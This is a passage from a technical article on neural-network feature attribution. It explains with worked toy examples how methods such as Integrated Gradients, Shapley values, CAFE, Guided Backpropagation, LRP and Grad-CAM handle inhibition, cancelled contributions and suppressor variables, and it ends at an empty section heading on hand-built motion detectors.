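Another common requirement is sensitivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it to mean that if the input differs from the baseline in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Sensitivity doesn't apply here either, because both features differ from the baseline and the outputs are equal. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but the same paper notes that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

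Sensitivity does apply if the baseline is a patient with chest pain alone. On the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the pre-activation is 0.9 − α. The gradient for b is −1 until α reaches 0.9 and zero afterwards, so Integrated Gradients gives b a score of −0.9. The Rescale rule gives the same score, because Δy/Δz is now −0.9/−1 = 0.9. Both methods can detect the suppression if the unit fires at the baseline, but choosing this baseline requires already suspecting that b suppresses the unit.

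A positive bias can also reveal suppression, without a special baseline. The unit ReLU(1 − e), which encodes the absence of an eye, outputs 1 for a blank picture, where e = 0. At e = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients from a blank baseline gives 2 × (−1) × ½ = −1, because the unit is active for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input. So these methods can show suppression when the unit's positive potential comes from a bias, and miss it when the potential comes from another feature that the baseline also lacks.

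The four gradient-like methods agree so closely partly because of the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that, for smooth models, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and a different sensitivity axiom returns a gradient multiplied by the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. This sensitivity axiom requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. If small changes to the model change the scores only slightly, the model's largest curvature limits the size of the remainder.

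The argument covers ReLU networks by replacing each kink with a smooth curve. But a sharper bend has more curvature, so the bound on the remainder becomes very loose for the units discussed here. Shapley values satisfy all three axioms and still return 0.45 and −0.45 where gradient times input returns zeros. The theorem explains why popular methods often look alike, but it doesn't rule out a method that shows suppression.

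### When there is more than one inhibitor

Occlusion fails when either of two inhibitors would be enough to suppress a unit, although it seems the best choice for the heart-attack unit. For example, ReLU(p − q − r) outputs 0 when all three inputs are 1. Removing either q or r leaves the output at 0, because the other still cancels p. Removing p also leaves it at 0, so all three inputs score 0. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same point about inputs whose effect has saturated.

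Shapley values still show the suppression, but they shrink as inhibitors are added. The excitation p changes the output only if it is added before both inhibitors, q and r. This happens in a third of the orders, so p scores 1/3 and q and r score −1/6 each. With nine inhibitors, each strong enough alone to cancel p, p would score only 1/10. RevealCancel puts the inhibitors in a single group, so p keeps a score of 0.5 and q and r get −0.25 each. The two methods therefore agree on the heart-attack unit but not in general.

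RevealCancel has some support from an experiment on handwritten digits, in which Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution scores to choose which pixels to erase so that a network would classify one digit as another. RevealCancel did better than the other backward-pass methods they tried. Integrated Gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, and they take this to mean that flat regions were rarely a problem on these images. They also argue that zero scores are sometimes preferable. If a unit stays below its threshold because its inputs are only noise, RevealCancel can assign scores to that noise, while the Rescale rule filters it out.

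### Attributing to the pre-activation

The simplest fix for a silent unit is to explain its pre-activation instead of its output. For the heart-attack unit, the pre-activation is 0.9a − b. Because this is linear, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give 0.9 for a and −1 for b, which add up to −0.1. The score for b is slightly larger in magnitude than its effect on the output, because the last 0.1 of inhibition only pushes the pre-activation below zero, where the output stays at zero.

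This repair removes only the last ReLU. Suppose the target is the pre-activation of the banana unit,

t = 2c − 3 × ReLU(r − s)

where c measures a yellow curve, r a dark round spot, and s the speckling of ripe peel, which silences the eye detector in the second term. With c = 1, r = 1 and s = 2, the eye detector is silent and t is 2. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale give c the whole 2 and give r and s nothing. Yet without the speckling the eye detector would output 1 and t would be −1, so the speckling raised t by 3. Disinhibition through a silenced unit stays hidden wherever the target is, as long as that unit lies between the target and the inputs.

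Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the scores that go into the softmax instead of the probabilities that come out, because the probabilities saturate. But attributions for these scores miss the suppression that comes from competition between classes. If an eye adds 3 to the "duck" score and nothing to the "banana" score, its attribution for "banana" is 0, although it makes that class much less probable. They therefore subtract a feature's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. With only these two classes, the mean is 1.5, so the eye gets −1.5 for "banana" and +1.5 for "duck".

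### Netting

A score can also be zero because large contributions have cancelled before anyone sees them, which is called netting here. It can happen even when every unit is active. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two positive inputs:

o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

With i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2, the hidden unit is active and o is 2. i₁ adds 3 to the output directly and subtracts 3 through the hidden unit. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale all add these two effects, so they assign 0 to i₁ and the entire output to i₂. RevealCancel assigns 1 to each input, which better reflects that the output depends on both.

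RevealCancel fails on another small network that Dejl and colleagues discuss. It computes XNOR, which is 1 when two binary inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. One way to write it is

y = 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

At a = b = 1, each input excites one hidden unit and inhibits the other. In either order, adding the first input lowers the output from 1 to 0, and adding the second raises it back to 1. Each input's Shapley value is therefore the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. RevealCancel also gives both inputs a score of 0. A network that ignores both inputs and always outputs 1 would get the same scores.

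Hamblin and colleagues deal with netting by keeping two totals. They choose a feature and an earlier layer, and multiply each activation hᵢ in that layer by the gradient of the feature's pre-activation with respect to it. This gives a list of scores Sᵢ. They then add up the positive scores and the negative scores separately:

E⁺ = Σ max(Sᵢ, 0)

E⁻ = Σ max(−Sᵢ, 0)

The usual total is E⁺ − E⁻. The results below are for the three-input banana unit introduced at the start, which has weights of 2 for yellow, 3 for curve and −4 for feathers.

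| Patch of the picture | E⁺ | E⁻ | E⁺ − E⁻ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Duck's bill with feathers around it | 5 | 8 | −3 | 0 |
| Grey wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey pigeon | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

The duck, the wall and the pigeon all have an activation of 0, but their E⁺ and E⁻ totals differ. Only the duck has large values for both, which marks it as a case where inhibition changed the output. (The pre-activation is 1 lower than E⁺ − E⁻ in every row because the bias is not an input and gets no score.) To find maximally tense images for a real feature, Hamblin and colleagues take images with pre-activations slightly below zero and select those with the largest E⁺ + E⁻.

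Heatmaps can also keep excitation and inhibition separate. A convolutional layer has many channels at each image position, and an ordinary heatmap adds up their scores, so excitation and inhibition at the same position can cancel out. Hamblin and colleagues compute a positive and a negative sum at each position, then color excitation red, inhibition blue, and positions with both green. For the curve detector in InceptionV1, some tense images contain an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, which is easy to interpret. In others, both effects come from the same place, and the map cannot show what distinguishes them.

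The totals E⁺ and E⁻ are informative only if their difference tracks the value it is supposed to explain. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for 20 randomly chosen class scores in several networks, using all the ImageNet validation images. For most layers, the correlation between the total attribution and the class score was close to 1. It fell sharply when they attributed to pixels, and batch normalization layers also disrupted it. A high correlation doesn't establish completeness, because the total could still be off by a constant or a scale factor. The results still support using E⁺ and E⁻ between layers inside a network, but not between a class score and the pixels.

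Splitting the scores into positive and negative totals at the end cannot recover effects that have already cancelled. If an activation excites the feature by 3 along one path and inhibits it by 3 along another, its score is 0 before the split, and it adds nothing to either total. To capture both effects, an attribution method has to track excitation and inhibition separately all the way through the network.

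### Conflict-aware scores

CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), the method of Dejl and colleagues, does this. It rests on a formal definition of conflict. A set of features C counteracts another set C′ if

[f(x) − f(x without C)] / [f(x without C) − f(x without C and C′)] < 0

where "without" means set to the reference value. The numerator is the effect of C, and the denominator is the effect that C′ has when C is missing. For the heart-attack unit, with b as C and a as C′, the ratio is (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1, so b counteracts a. In the other direction both parts are 0 and the ratio is undefined, so a does not counteract b. Two sets are in conflict if either counteracts the other. The size of the counteraction is the smaller of the two effects, here 0.9.

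A method underreports a conflict if the counteracted feature's score is smaller than the size of the conflict, or if the two sides do not get opposite signs. It hides the conflict if the counteracted feature scores 0 or the signs are not opposite. By these definitions, the Shapley values of 0.45 and −0.45 underreport the conflict. Occlusion hides it because a scores 0, even though it gives b the right value. To meet this standard, a method must show both the suppressor and the full effect that the counteracted feature would have had without it.

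CAFE computes its scores in four steps:

1. Subtract the reference from the input. Record the positive differences in one list and the sizes of the negative differences in another.
2. At each linear layer, multiply both lists by the sizes of the weights. A positive weight keeps a contribution in the same list, and a negative weight moves it to the other. Each bias joins the list that matches its sign.
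3. At each nonlinearity, work out how much of each list passes through. One calculation counts only effects visible in the unit's output, and another also counts effects that cancelled. The conflict sensitivity constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second calculation.
4. Go back from the chosen output to the inputs, dividing the positive and negative totals among the features and biases that produced them.

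The result is a positive and a negative score for each feature, along with two scores for the biases. Subtracting one of a feature's scores from the other gives a single score for comparison with other methods.

With a ReLU and a reference of zero, the third step has two cases. Let P be the positive total reaching a unit and N the size of the negative total. If P is larger than N, both totals pass through unchanged, whatever c is. Otherwise the unit outputs zero, and c × P passes through on each side. For the heart-attack unit, P is 0.9 and N is 1, so with c = 1, a scores 0.9 and b scores −0.9. The size of b's score is the smaller of N and P, which is exactly how much the inhibition lowers the output. With c = 0.5 the scores are 0.45 and −0.45, and with c = 0 both are zero.

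CAFE also handles the earlier failures. For the banana unit with a silenced eye detector, it gives the speckling a score of +3 when c is 1, which equals the effect of removing it. For XNOR, Dejl and colleagues report positive and negative scores of 1 for each input, and a positive score of 1 for the bias. Subtracting each input's negative score from its positive score would give 0 again, so the two scores have to stay separate here.

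Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE never underreports or hides a minimal conflict at a single unit, where minimal means that no smaller sets of features would conflict. The theorem requires c = 1, a reference input of zero, and a multilayer perceptron with ReLU units. It doesn't cover conflicts between a network's inputs and its final output, which Dejl and colleagues think a single score per feature often cannot capture. Another theorem, which holds for every c, shows that CAFE satisfies completeness. The completeness sum starts from the network's output on the reference input with all biases removed, because CAFE scores the biases separately.

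### How CAFE performs on real data

Dejl and colleagues compared CAFE with nine other methods on seven tabular datasets. Their main measure was infidelity, or how badly the scores predict the change in a network's output when the inputs change substantially. The table shows the multilayer perceptron results for the smaller of the two sizes of input change they tested. Infidelity's scale depends on the dataset, so values are comparable only within a row.

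| Dataset | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12.85 | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.94 | 12.06 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 14.52 | 13.81 | 12.39 | 11.89 | 12.13 |
| Adult (income) | 27.554 | 27.578 | 27.598 | 27.549 | 27.552 |
| German (credit) | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Titanic (survival) | 4.93 | 4.82 | 5.17 | 4.82 | 5.26 |
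| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 625.75 | 618.00 | 577.80 | 605.52 | 617.01 |

With c = 0.5, CAFE matched or beat every method of comparable speed. Its advantage was clear on HELOC and tiny or absent on Adult, German and Titanic. Shapley sampling was clearly better on Covertype but took about 16 seconds, compared with 1.5 for CAFE. With c = 0, CAFE's results matched those of gradient times input on every dataset except Covertype, so the improvement on HELOC must come from counting cancelled contributions.

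The evidence is less clear for FT-Transformers, which are attention-based networks for tabular data. CAFE with c = 0.5 beat the comparably fast methods on five of the seven datasets. But on the German data, CAFE scored 0.88 with c = 0 and 0.89 with c = 0.5, while the best of the other methods scored 0.96. Because changing c barely changed the score, almost all of the gap between CAFE and the best other method has nothing to do with conflicts.

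The setting the theorem covers, c = 1, did worse than c = 0.5 on most of the perceptrons in the table, and worse than gradient times input on Titanic and MIMIC-IV. Dejl and colleagues suggest that conflicts in real data are more complex and that the scores capture them more noisily. The benchmark also leaves out RevealCancel, the existing method closest to CAFE in purpose. Infidelity measures how well scores predict outputs in general, so it is only indirect evidence that a method identifies suppressors correctly. Tests on networks with known answers check this more directly.

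CAFE can also exaggerate a feature's effect. The network ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) outputs 0 for every x, but at x = 1 CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of +1 and the bias a score of −1. CAFE works unit by unit, so it counts a cancelled effect that could never have reached the output. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. CAFE gives up this property to report what happens inside the network.

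Attribution scores can also be wrong for smooth nonlinearities such as GELU. If a GELU unit receives −2 from one input and −5 from another, its output is almost exactly 0. CAFE gives both inputs a score of 0, even though the output would be about −0.05 without the −5. Other methods can have much larger errors. In an example from Dejl and colleagues, an inhibiting input could raise the output by at most 0.16, by pushing the unit past the dip in the curve, yet gradient times input gives it a score of 8.69.

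For transformers, CAFE treats the attention pattern and the statistics used in layer normalization as constants. It therefore cannot show suppression caused by attention moving elsewhere, or by normalization scaling the feature down when other units' activations rise.

### The absent suppressor

All of these remedies work only when the suppressor is present in the input. For a photograph of a banana, the unit ReLU(2c − 3e) has c = 1 and e = 0. The unit fires partly because there is no eye, but every method that compares the input with a baseline of zero gives the eye a score of 0. CAFE does too, because it satisfies missingness, a property that requires a score of 0 for any feature that equals its reference value.

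The plain gradient is an exception, since it gives e a value of −3. But this is just the weight, which is the same for every picture that activates the unit. It also rarely propagates back to the pixels. If the eye detector is a ReLU unit with a pre-activation below zero, its gradient is zero, so no information about eyes reaches the heatmap.

Putting the suppressor in the baseline also gives its absence a score. If the baseline is the same yellow curve with an eye, c = 1 and e = 1, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the banana. Integrated Gradients then gives e a score of +2, which is the contribution of not having an eye. As with the heart-attack unit, this requires already knowing which suppressor to include.

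Hesse and colleagues propose a way to search for unknown suppressors, which they call non-target attribution. Instead of explaining the score for a class on pictures of that class, it explains the score on pictures of other things:

1. Choose a class or feature t.
2. Collect images from other classes, or a varied sample of images.
3. For each image, compute signed attribution scores for t, even though the image shows something else.
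4. Look for regions with negative scores. These are candidates for concepts whose absence t encodes.

For example, a network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout. A heatmap of a setter photograph cannot highlight that snout, because it isn't in the photograph. If the network uses the snout's absence, attributing the "Irish setter" score on a photograph of a spaniel should give the snout a negative attribution.

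Non-target attribution solves only the problem of the missing input, so it still needs a formula that works on units that output 0. On a picture of a duck's bill with an eye, the banana unit outputs 0, and gradient times input gives 0 for both the bill and the eye. Applying it to the pre-activation instead gives 2 for the bill and −3 for the eye. The problem is less serious for class scores because they usually have no ReLU after them, but units that output 0 in earlier layers can still cause attribution to miss a suppressor.

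Using the pre-activation also has a drawback, because the eye scores −3 even in a picture with no yellow curve to suppress. E⁺ is 2 for the duck and 0 for the eye alone, so computing it for each picture distinguishes the two cases.

Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative non-target score does not by itself prove an encoded absence, since attribution scores can be noisy. They found that the noise made little difference in the applications they studied. Only an intervention can confirm an encoded absence directly.

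## Saliency methods that discard negative contributions

Several of the best-known saliency methods remove the negative scores that non-target attribution is meant to find. Some take the absolute value of a finished map. Others set negative values to zero at each layer of the backward pass, which also changes the remaining positive scores.

### Where the negative values go

Take again the pre-activation of the banana unit with an eye detector below it:

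t = 2c − 3 × ReLU(r − s)

This time let the yellow curve c be 2, the dark spot r be 2 and the speckling s be 1. The eye detector's activation is then 1, and t is 4 − 3 = 1. Every unit is active, so zero gradients don't affect this example. Without the spot t would be 4, and without the speckling it would be −2, so the spot lowers t by 3 and the speckling raises it by 3.

The backward pass starts with a 1 at t. Multiplying by the weights gives 2 for c and −3 for the eye detector. The ordinary gradient carries the −3 through the detector's ReLU unchanged, because the detector is active. The weights of 1 and −1 below it then give −3 for the spot and 3 for the speckling.

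An absolute-value map drops the sign after this pass. The usual version adds up the absolute gradients of a pixel's colour channels. The spot and the speckling both score 3, although they have opposite effects. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) still uses this version as a standard baseline. Every map in that paper's comparison is non-negative, even the one from Integrated Gradients, whose formula gives signed scores.

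Deconvolution networks (DeconvNet), which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, and Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced the same year, change the pass itself. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the rules side by side. If R is the value that arrives at a ReLU from above and z is the unit's pre-activation, the value passed down is:

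- for the gradient, R if z is positive, and otherwise 0
- for DeconvNet, R if R is positive, and otherwise 0
- for Guided Backpropagation, R if both are positive, and otherwise 0

At the eye detector, R is −3, so DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation both replace it with 0. As a result, neither the spot nor the speckling gets a score. The speckling raises t by disinhibition, but its path runs through the value that both methods replaced with 0.

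DeconvNet ignores the ReLU's input z, so it can return nonzero values even when the unit is silent. When a patient has both symptoms, it returns 0.9 for a and −1 for b in the heart-attack unit ReLU(0.9a − b), while the gradient returns zero for both. But 0.9 and −1 are just the unit's weights, so they are the same for every patient.

Guided Backpropagation maps can still contain some negative values, because the rule acts only at ReLUs and the backward pass reaches the first layer's weights after the last ReLU. Inhibition in the first layer can therefore survive, but the rule discards inhibition in any later layer. For example, if the eye detector excited the banana unit instead of inhibiting it, the speckling would get a negative score.

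Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes down shares of the output instead of gradients. It starts with the value of the output, called its relevance, and divides this among the units below according to their contributions. Under the z+ rule, only positive contributions get a share:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ(wₖⱼhₖ)⁺] × Rⱼ

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The contributions to t are 4 from c and −3 from the eye detector. Only c's contribution is positive, so c gets the whole relevance of 1. The scores add up to the output, so completeness holds even though the map omits the −3.

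| Method | Yellow curve | Dark spot | Speckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect on t | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Absolute gradient | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −6 | 3 |
| DeconvNet | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that drops negatives only once. It works on the channels of the last convolutional layer. Each channel k has a map Aᵏ of its activations across the picture, and a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over all positions. The heatmap is

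ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a picture has two positions, with a yellow curve of strength 2 on the left and an eye of strength 1 on the right. The "banana" score is the sum of 2 × curve − 3 × eye over both positions, so the left contributes 4 and the right contributes −3. The final ReLU changes these values to 4 and 0, which makes the eye look as irrelevant as empty background. If the curve and the eye share one position, the sum there is 1, and the eye only makes the support for "banana" look weaker.

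The zero point of that final ReLU is also somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Softmax*, by Oh and Noh, traces one distortion in maps of this kind to the softmax, which gives the same probabilities if every class score rises by the same amount, and that amount can depend on the picture. For example, adding 4 × eye to every class score changes no probability, but it changes the eye's weight for "banana" from −3 to 1, so Grad-CAM would show the eye as evidence for a banana. Subtracting the mean across classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, removes this ambiguity.

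### Reasons for dropping them, and variants that do not

Saliency methods that discard negative contributions were mostly designed to produce cleaner images, because gradient maps of deep networks look noisy. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that Guided Backpropagation blocks negative gradients because they lower the activation of the unit that the map should explain, and that blocking them makes the map sharper.

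*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses Guided Backpropagation to show only evidence that features are present. A pixel can also raise the output by depressing an intermediate feature, but it is then evidence that the feature is absent. Grad-CAM's final ReLU has a similar purpose. It removes regions with negative values, which often belong to other objects in the picture.

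These are good reasons to discard negative contributions if the aim is to outline the object the network classified. But a region left blank in such a map may still have suppressed the class.

Saliency maps can be made less noisy without discarding negative contributions. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, Satkiewicz (2025) attributes the noise to the ReLU's abrupt switch between on and off. Satkiewicz makes the switch gradual in the backward pass only, so that weakly excited units count for less, and leaves the negative weights in place. The resulting maps looked much clearer on three standard classifiers. Satkiewicz describes the theory behind them as preliminary and partly speculative, but the maps are clearer whether or not the theory is right.

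Grad-CAM's counterfactual map shows negative evidence by reversing the sign of every weight αₖ before the ReLU. In the example with two positions, it gives 0 for the curve and 3 for the eye. The ordinary and counterfactual maps together contain the same information as the signed sum, but neither can separate a curve and an eye that share a position.

LRP's alpha-beta rule keeps both positive and negative contributions. It divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the scores for the curve, the spot and the speckling are 2, −2 and 1. The signs are now right, and the scores still add up to 1. But their sizes depend on the user's choice of α and β. With α = 3 and β = 2, the scores for the same network are 3, −6 and 4.

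### Tests with other classes and random weights

If a saliency map explains why a network chose one class, computing it for a different class should change it. Nie and colleagues confirmed that gradient maps of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, change greatly with the class, while DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change. They picked two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

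A small convolutional network with random weights has learned nothing about objects. Yet if it has enough filters, its Guided Backpropagation map has been proved to approximate the input picture itself, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

A patch of two pixels shows why. Let its values be (1, 0), and let eight filters of equal length point in evenly spaced directions. Only three respond: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The gradient is the sum of these three, each multiplied by its weight to the class score. If the weights are 1, −1 and 1, the gradient is (1, −1.41), about 55 degrees away from the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight, although that weight helped distinguish this class from the others. The remaining sum is (1.71, −0.71), only 22.5 degrees away from the patch. With many more filters, the sideways parts of this sum cancel,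 and it points almost exactly along the patch.

To recover the input image from a random network, Guided Backpropagation must exclude both negative weights and filters that did not respond. The gradient keeps the negative weights and DeconvNet keeps the filters that did not respond, so both return noise. With max pooling, DeconvNet also recovers the image, because pooling mostly selects filters that did respond.

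Small filters also help, because a small patch needs fewer of them. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected network gave a worse result than 64 convolutional filters, even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. This makes the map seem to show the network focusing on the object. But Nie and colleagues got almost the same map from VGG-16 after randomising its final dense layers, which combine the evidence into class scores. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

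In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more general test that replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map explains the network, it should change when the network's output changes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) and confirmed that randomising the last layer leaves Guided Backpropagation maps the same. They also found that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers, so part of the 2018 result was an artefact.

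Sixt and colleagues showed that the z+ rule fails for a different reason. Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other one. Relevance that starts entirely on the first unit is split 0.7 to 0.3 after one layer, 0.58 to 0.42 after two, and 0.505 to 0.495 after five. Relevance that starts on the second unit is split 0.495 to 0.505 after five layers, so the result is almost the same whichever class is chosen at the top.

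Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect on 200 images per network. They compared each image's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical maps. The methods they had found to converge, by theory or by measurement, scored very close to 1, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a second test, they started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors. The two results became almost parallel (cosine similarity of at least 0.99) for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the plain form of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input.

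DeepLIFT passes because negative weights can turn positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. The same exchange gives the speckling credit for silencing an inhibitor. When Sixt and colleagues removed it, DeepLIFT failed like the others. Keeping some negative terms is not always enough, since the alpha-beta rule still converged with its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, and larger values gave noisy maps.

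Grad-CAM avoids this failure because it uses the ordinary gradient and discards negative values only at the end. In the original tests, people distinguished classes better using the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps than using Guided Backpropagation or deconvolution alone. When a picture contains only one object, a map that outlines it looks right whichever class the map is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the weakness of the other methods went unnoticed partly because standard datasets have one object per picture.

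### What newer work confirms and revises

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) attribute the behaviour of Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule to the deletion of negative terms, which pulls the backward signal towards each layer's activations and finally towards the input image. Their proof of image recovery requires random weights that favour no direction, but not the Gaussian weights that Nie and colleagues assumed. In VGG-16, non-Gaussian weights that favour no direction recovered the image about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights that favour some directions did clearly worse.

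They also correct the conclusion that the top layers cannot affect the map. Replacing the top weights of VGG-16 with random numbers left the maps largely intact, but setting most of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. They argue that randomisation changes little because random weights still align the signal with the activations. They therefore read the map as a display of the input information that the network uses, not as a set of scores. This reading is more favourable to the methods, but it no longer distinguishes information that supports a class from information that counts against it.

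In newer tests, some saliency maps still barely depend on the class. *CASE* (2025) measured the overlap between the maps for a network's two most probable classes. On VGG, the overlap for most methods exceeded 50%, the paper's limit for class sensitivity.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, found that comparing classes can recover much of the missing information. They compute a map for each of several classes, divide the scores by 0.1 to sharpen the contrast, and apply a softmax across the classes at every pixel. If a pixel scores 0.6 for "banana" and 0.4 for "duck", the softmax gives "banana" a share of 0.88, and the pixel's final score in the banana map is 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53. If the scores are swapped, the share for "banana" is 0.12, and the pixel is blank in the banana map because this is below an equal split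 of 0.5.

The test used grids of four ImageNet photographs. A good map for one class should highlight only the quarter of the grid that shows that class. Precision is the fraction of the highlighted area that lies in the correct quarter, so a map that doesn't depend on the class would score about 0.25. Recall is the fraction of the correct quarter that the map highlights. The results below are for ResNet-50.

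| Method | Precision alone | Precision with comparison | Recall alone | Recall with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Guided Backpropagation alone did no better than chance, which agrees with the older tests. The jump to 0.83 means its maps do differ between classes in the right places, but too little to notice in a single map. Gains were smaller on a vision transformer and on ordinary photographs with several objects. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the 2026 version, extends the comparison to 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two.

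The comparison makes maps more specific to a class, but they still do not show inhibition. The method erases a pixel from a class's map when another class has a higher attribution there. A duck's eye would be blank in the banana map whether it suppressed "banana", supported only "duck", or did both.

### Suppressor variables

Some statisticians make nearly the opposite objection, that attribution methods give weight to inputs that should get none. Their objection concerns suppressor variables, which have little to do with the suppression of a feature. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines a suppressor as a variable that is unrelated to the target but influences a feature that the target also influences. The best possible model has to use the suppressor to remove the unrelated variation from that feature.

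In a hypothetical scan, y is the signal from a lesion and n is the scanner's brightness setting, which is unrelated to disease. The lesion area measures x₁ = y + n, and an empty corner measures x₂ = n, so a model can recover the signal exactly as x₁ − x₂. If y is 1 and n is 2, gradient times input gives 3 for the lesion area and −2 for the corner, even though the corner by itself contains no information about the disease.

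Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, count such a score as false-positive importance. Their method, PatternGAM, builds on activation patterns, which replace a linear model's weights w with

a = Cov(x)w / (wᵀCov(x)w)

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If y and n are independent and both have a variance of 1, the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), and the corner drops out. PatternGAM extends this to additive models, which add up a separate and possibly curved function of each input. It was significantly more accurate than popular attribution methods on a benchmark with known answers.

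Inhibition is a property of the network, but whether an input is a suppressor variable depends on the data, so either can occur without the other.

| | Informative about the target | Uninformative by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the output | A duck's eye, for the banana unit | The corner, in x₁ − x₂ |
| Raises the output | A yellow curve, for the banana unit | The corner, if x₁ = y − n and the model computes x₁ + x₂ |

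The last case shows that discarding negative contributions does not solve the statisticians' problem. With y = 1 and n = 2, x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 2, so the z+ rule assigns the whole output to the corner and nothing to the lesion area.

The two views conflict over the score of −2 in the original scan. An engineer needs it, because if the hospital starts blacking out the corners, x₂ becomes 0 and the model's output rises from 1 to 3. But it would mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease, for whom the activation pattern's zero is more useful. The same disagreement can arise inside a network over negative weights that only cancel interference from superposition, since their source may be statistically unrelated to what the unit detects.

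The statistical criterion can also reject features that matter. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature can be important only if it is associated with the target. If the four input combinations of XOR are equally common, neither input is associated with the output on its own, although together they determine it. Applying the condition to one input at a time would therefore classify both as unimportant.

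Suppressors may not be the main source of error in practice. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second version, half of each had one, so the watermark was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. A third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. When it no longer matched the class, their score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.92 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

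The heatmaps hardly reflected this. With five attribution methods, including deconvolution, Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, the watermark stood out in all three groups of networks, even those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector gave similar maps. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before measuring it. The signed scores might have separated the groups better, for example if the watermark counted consistently towards "dog" only in the networks that had learned to use it.

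## Experiments on small networks whose workings are known

In the watermark experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues controlled the training photographs, but nobody could tell from the networks' weights what each network did with a watermark. When a network has only a few weights, an experimenter can work out by hand what raises and what lowers each output, and count an attribution method as wrong if its scores leave something out.

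### A motion detector built by hand

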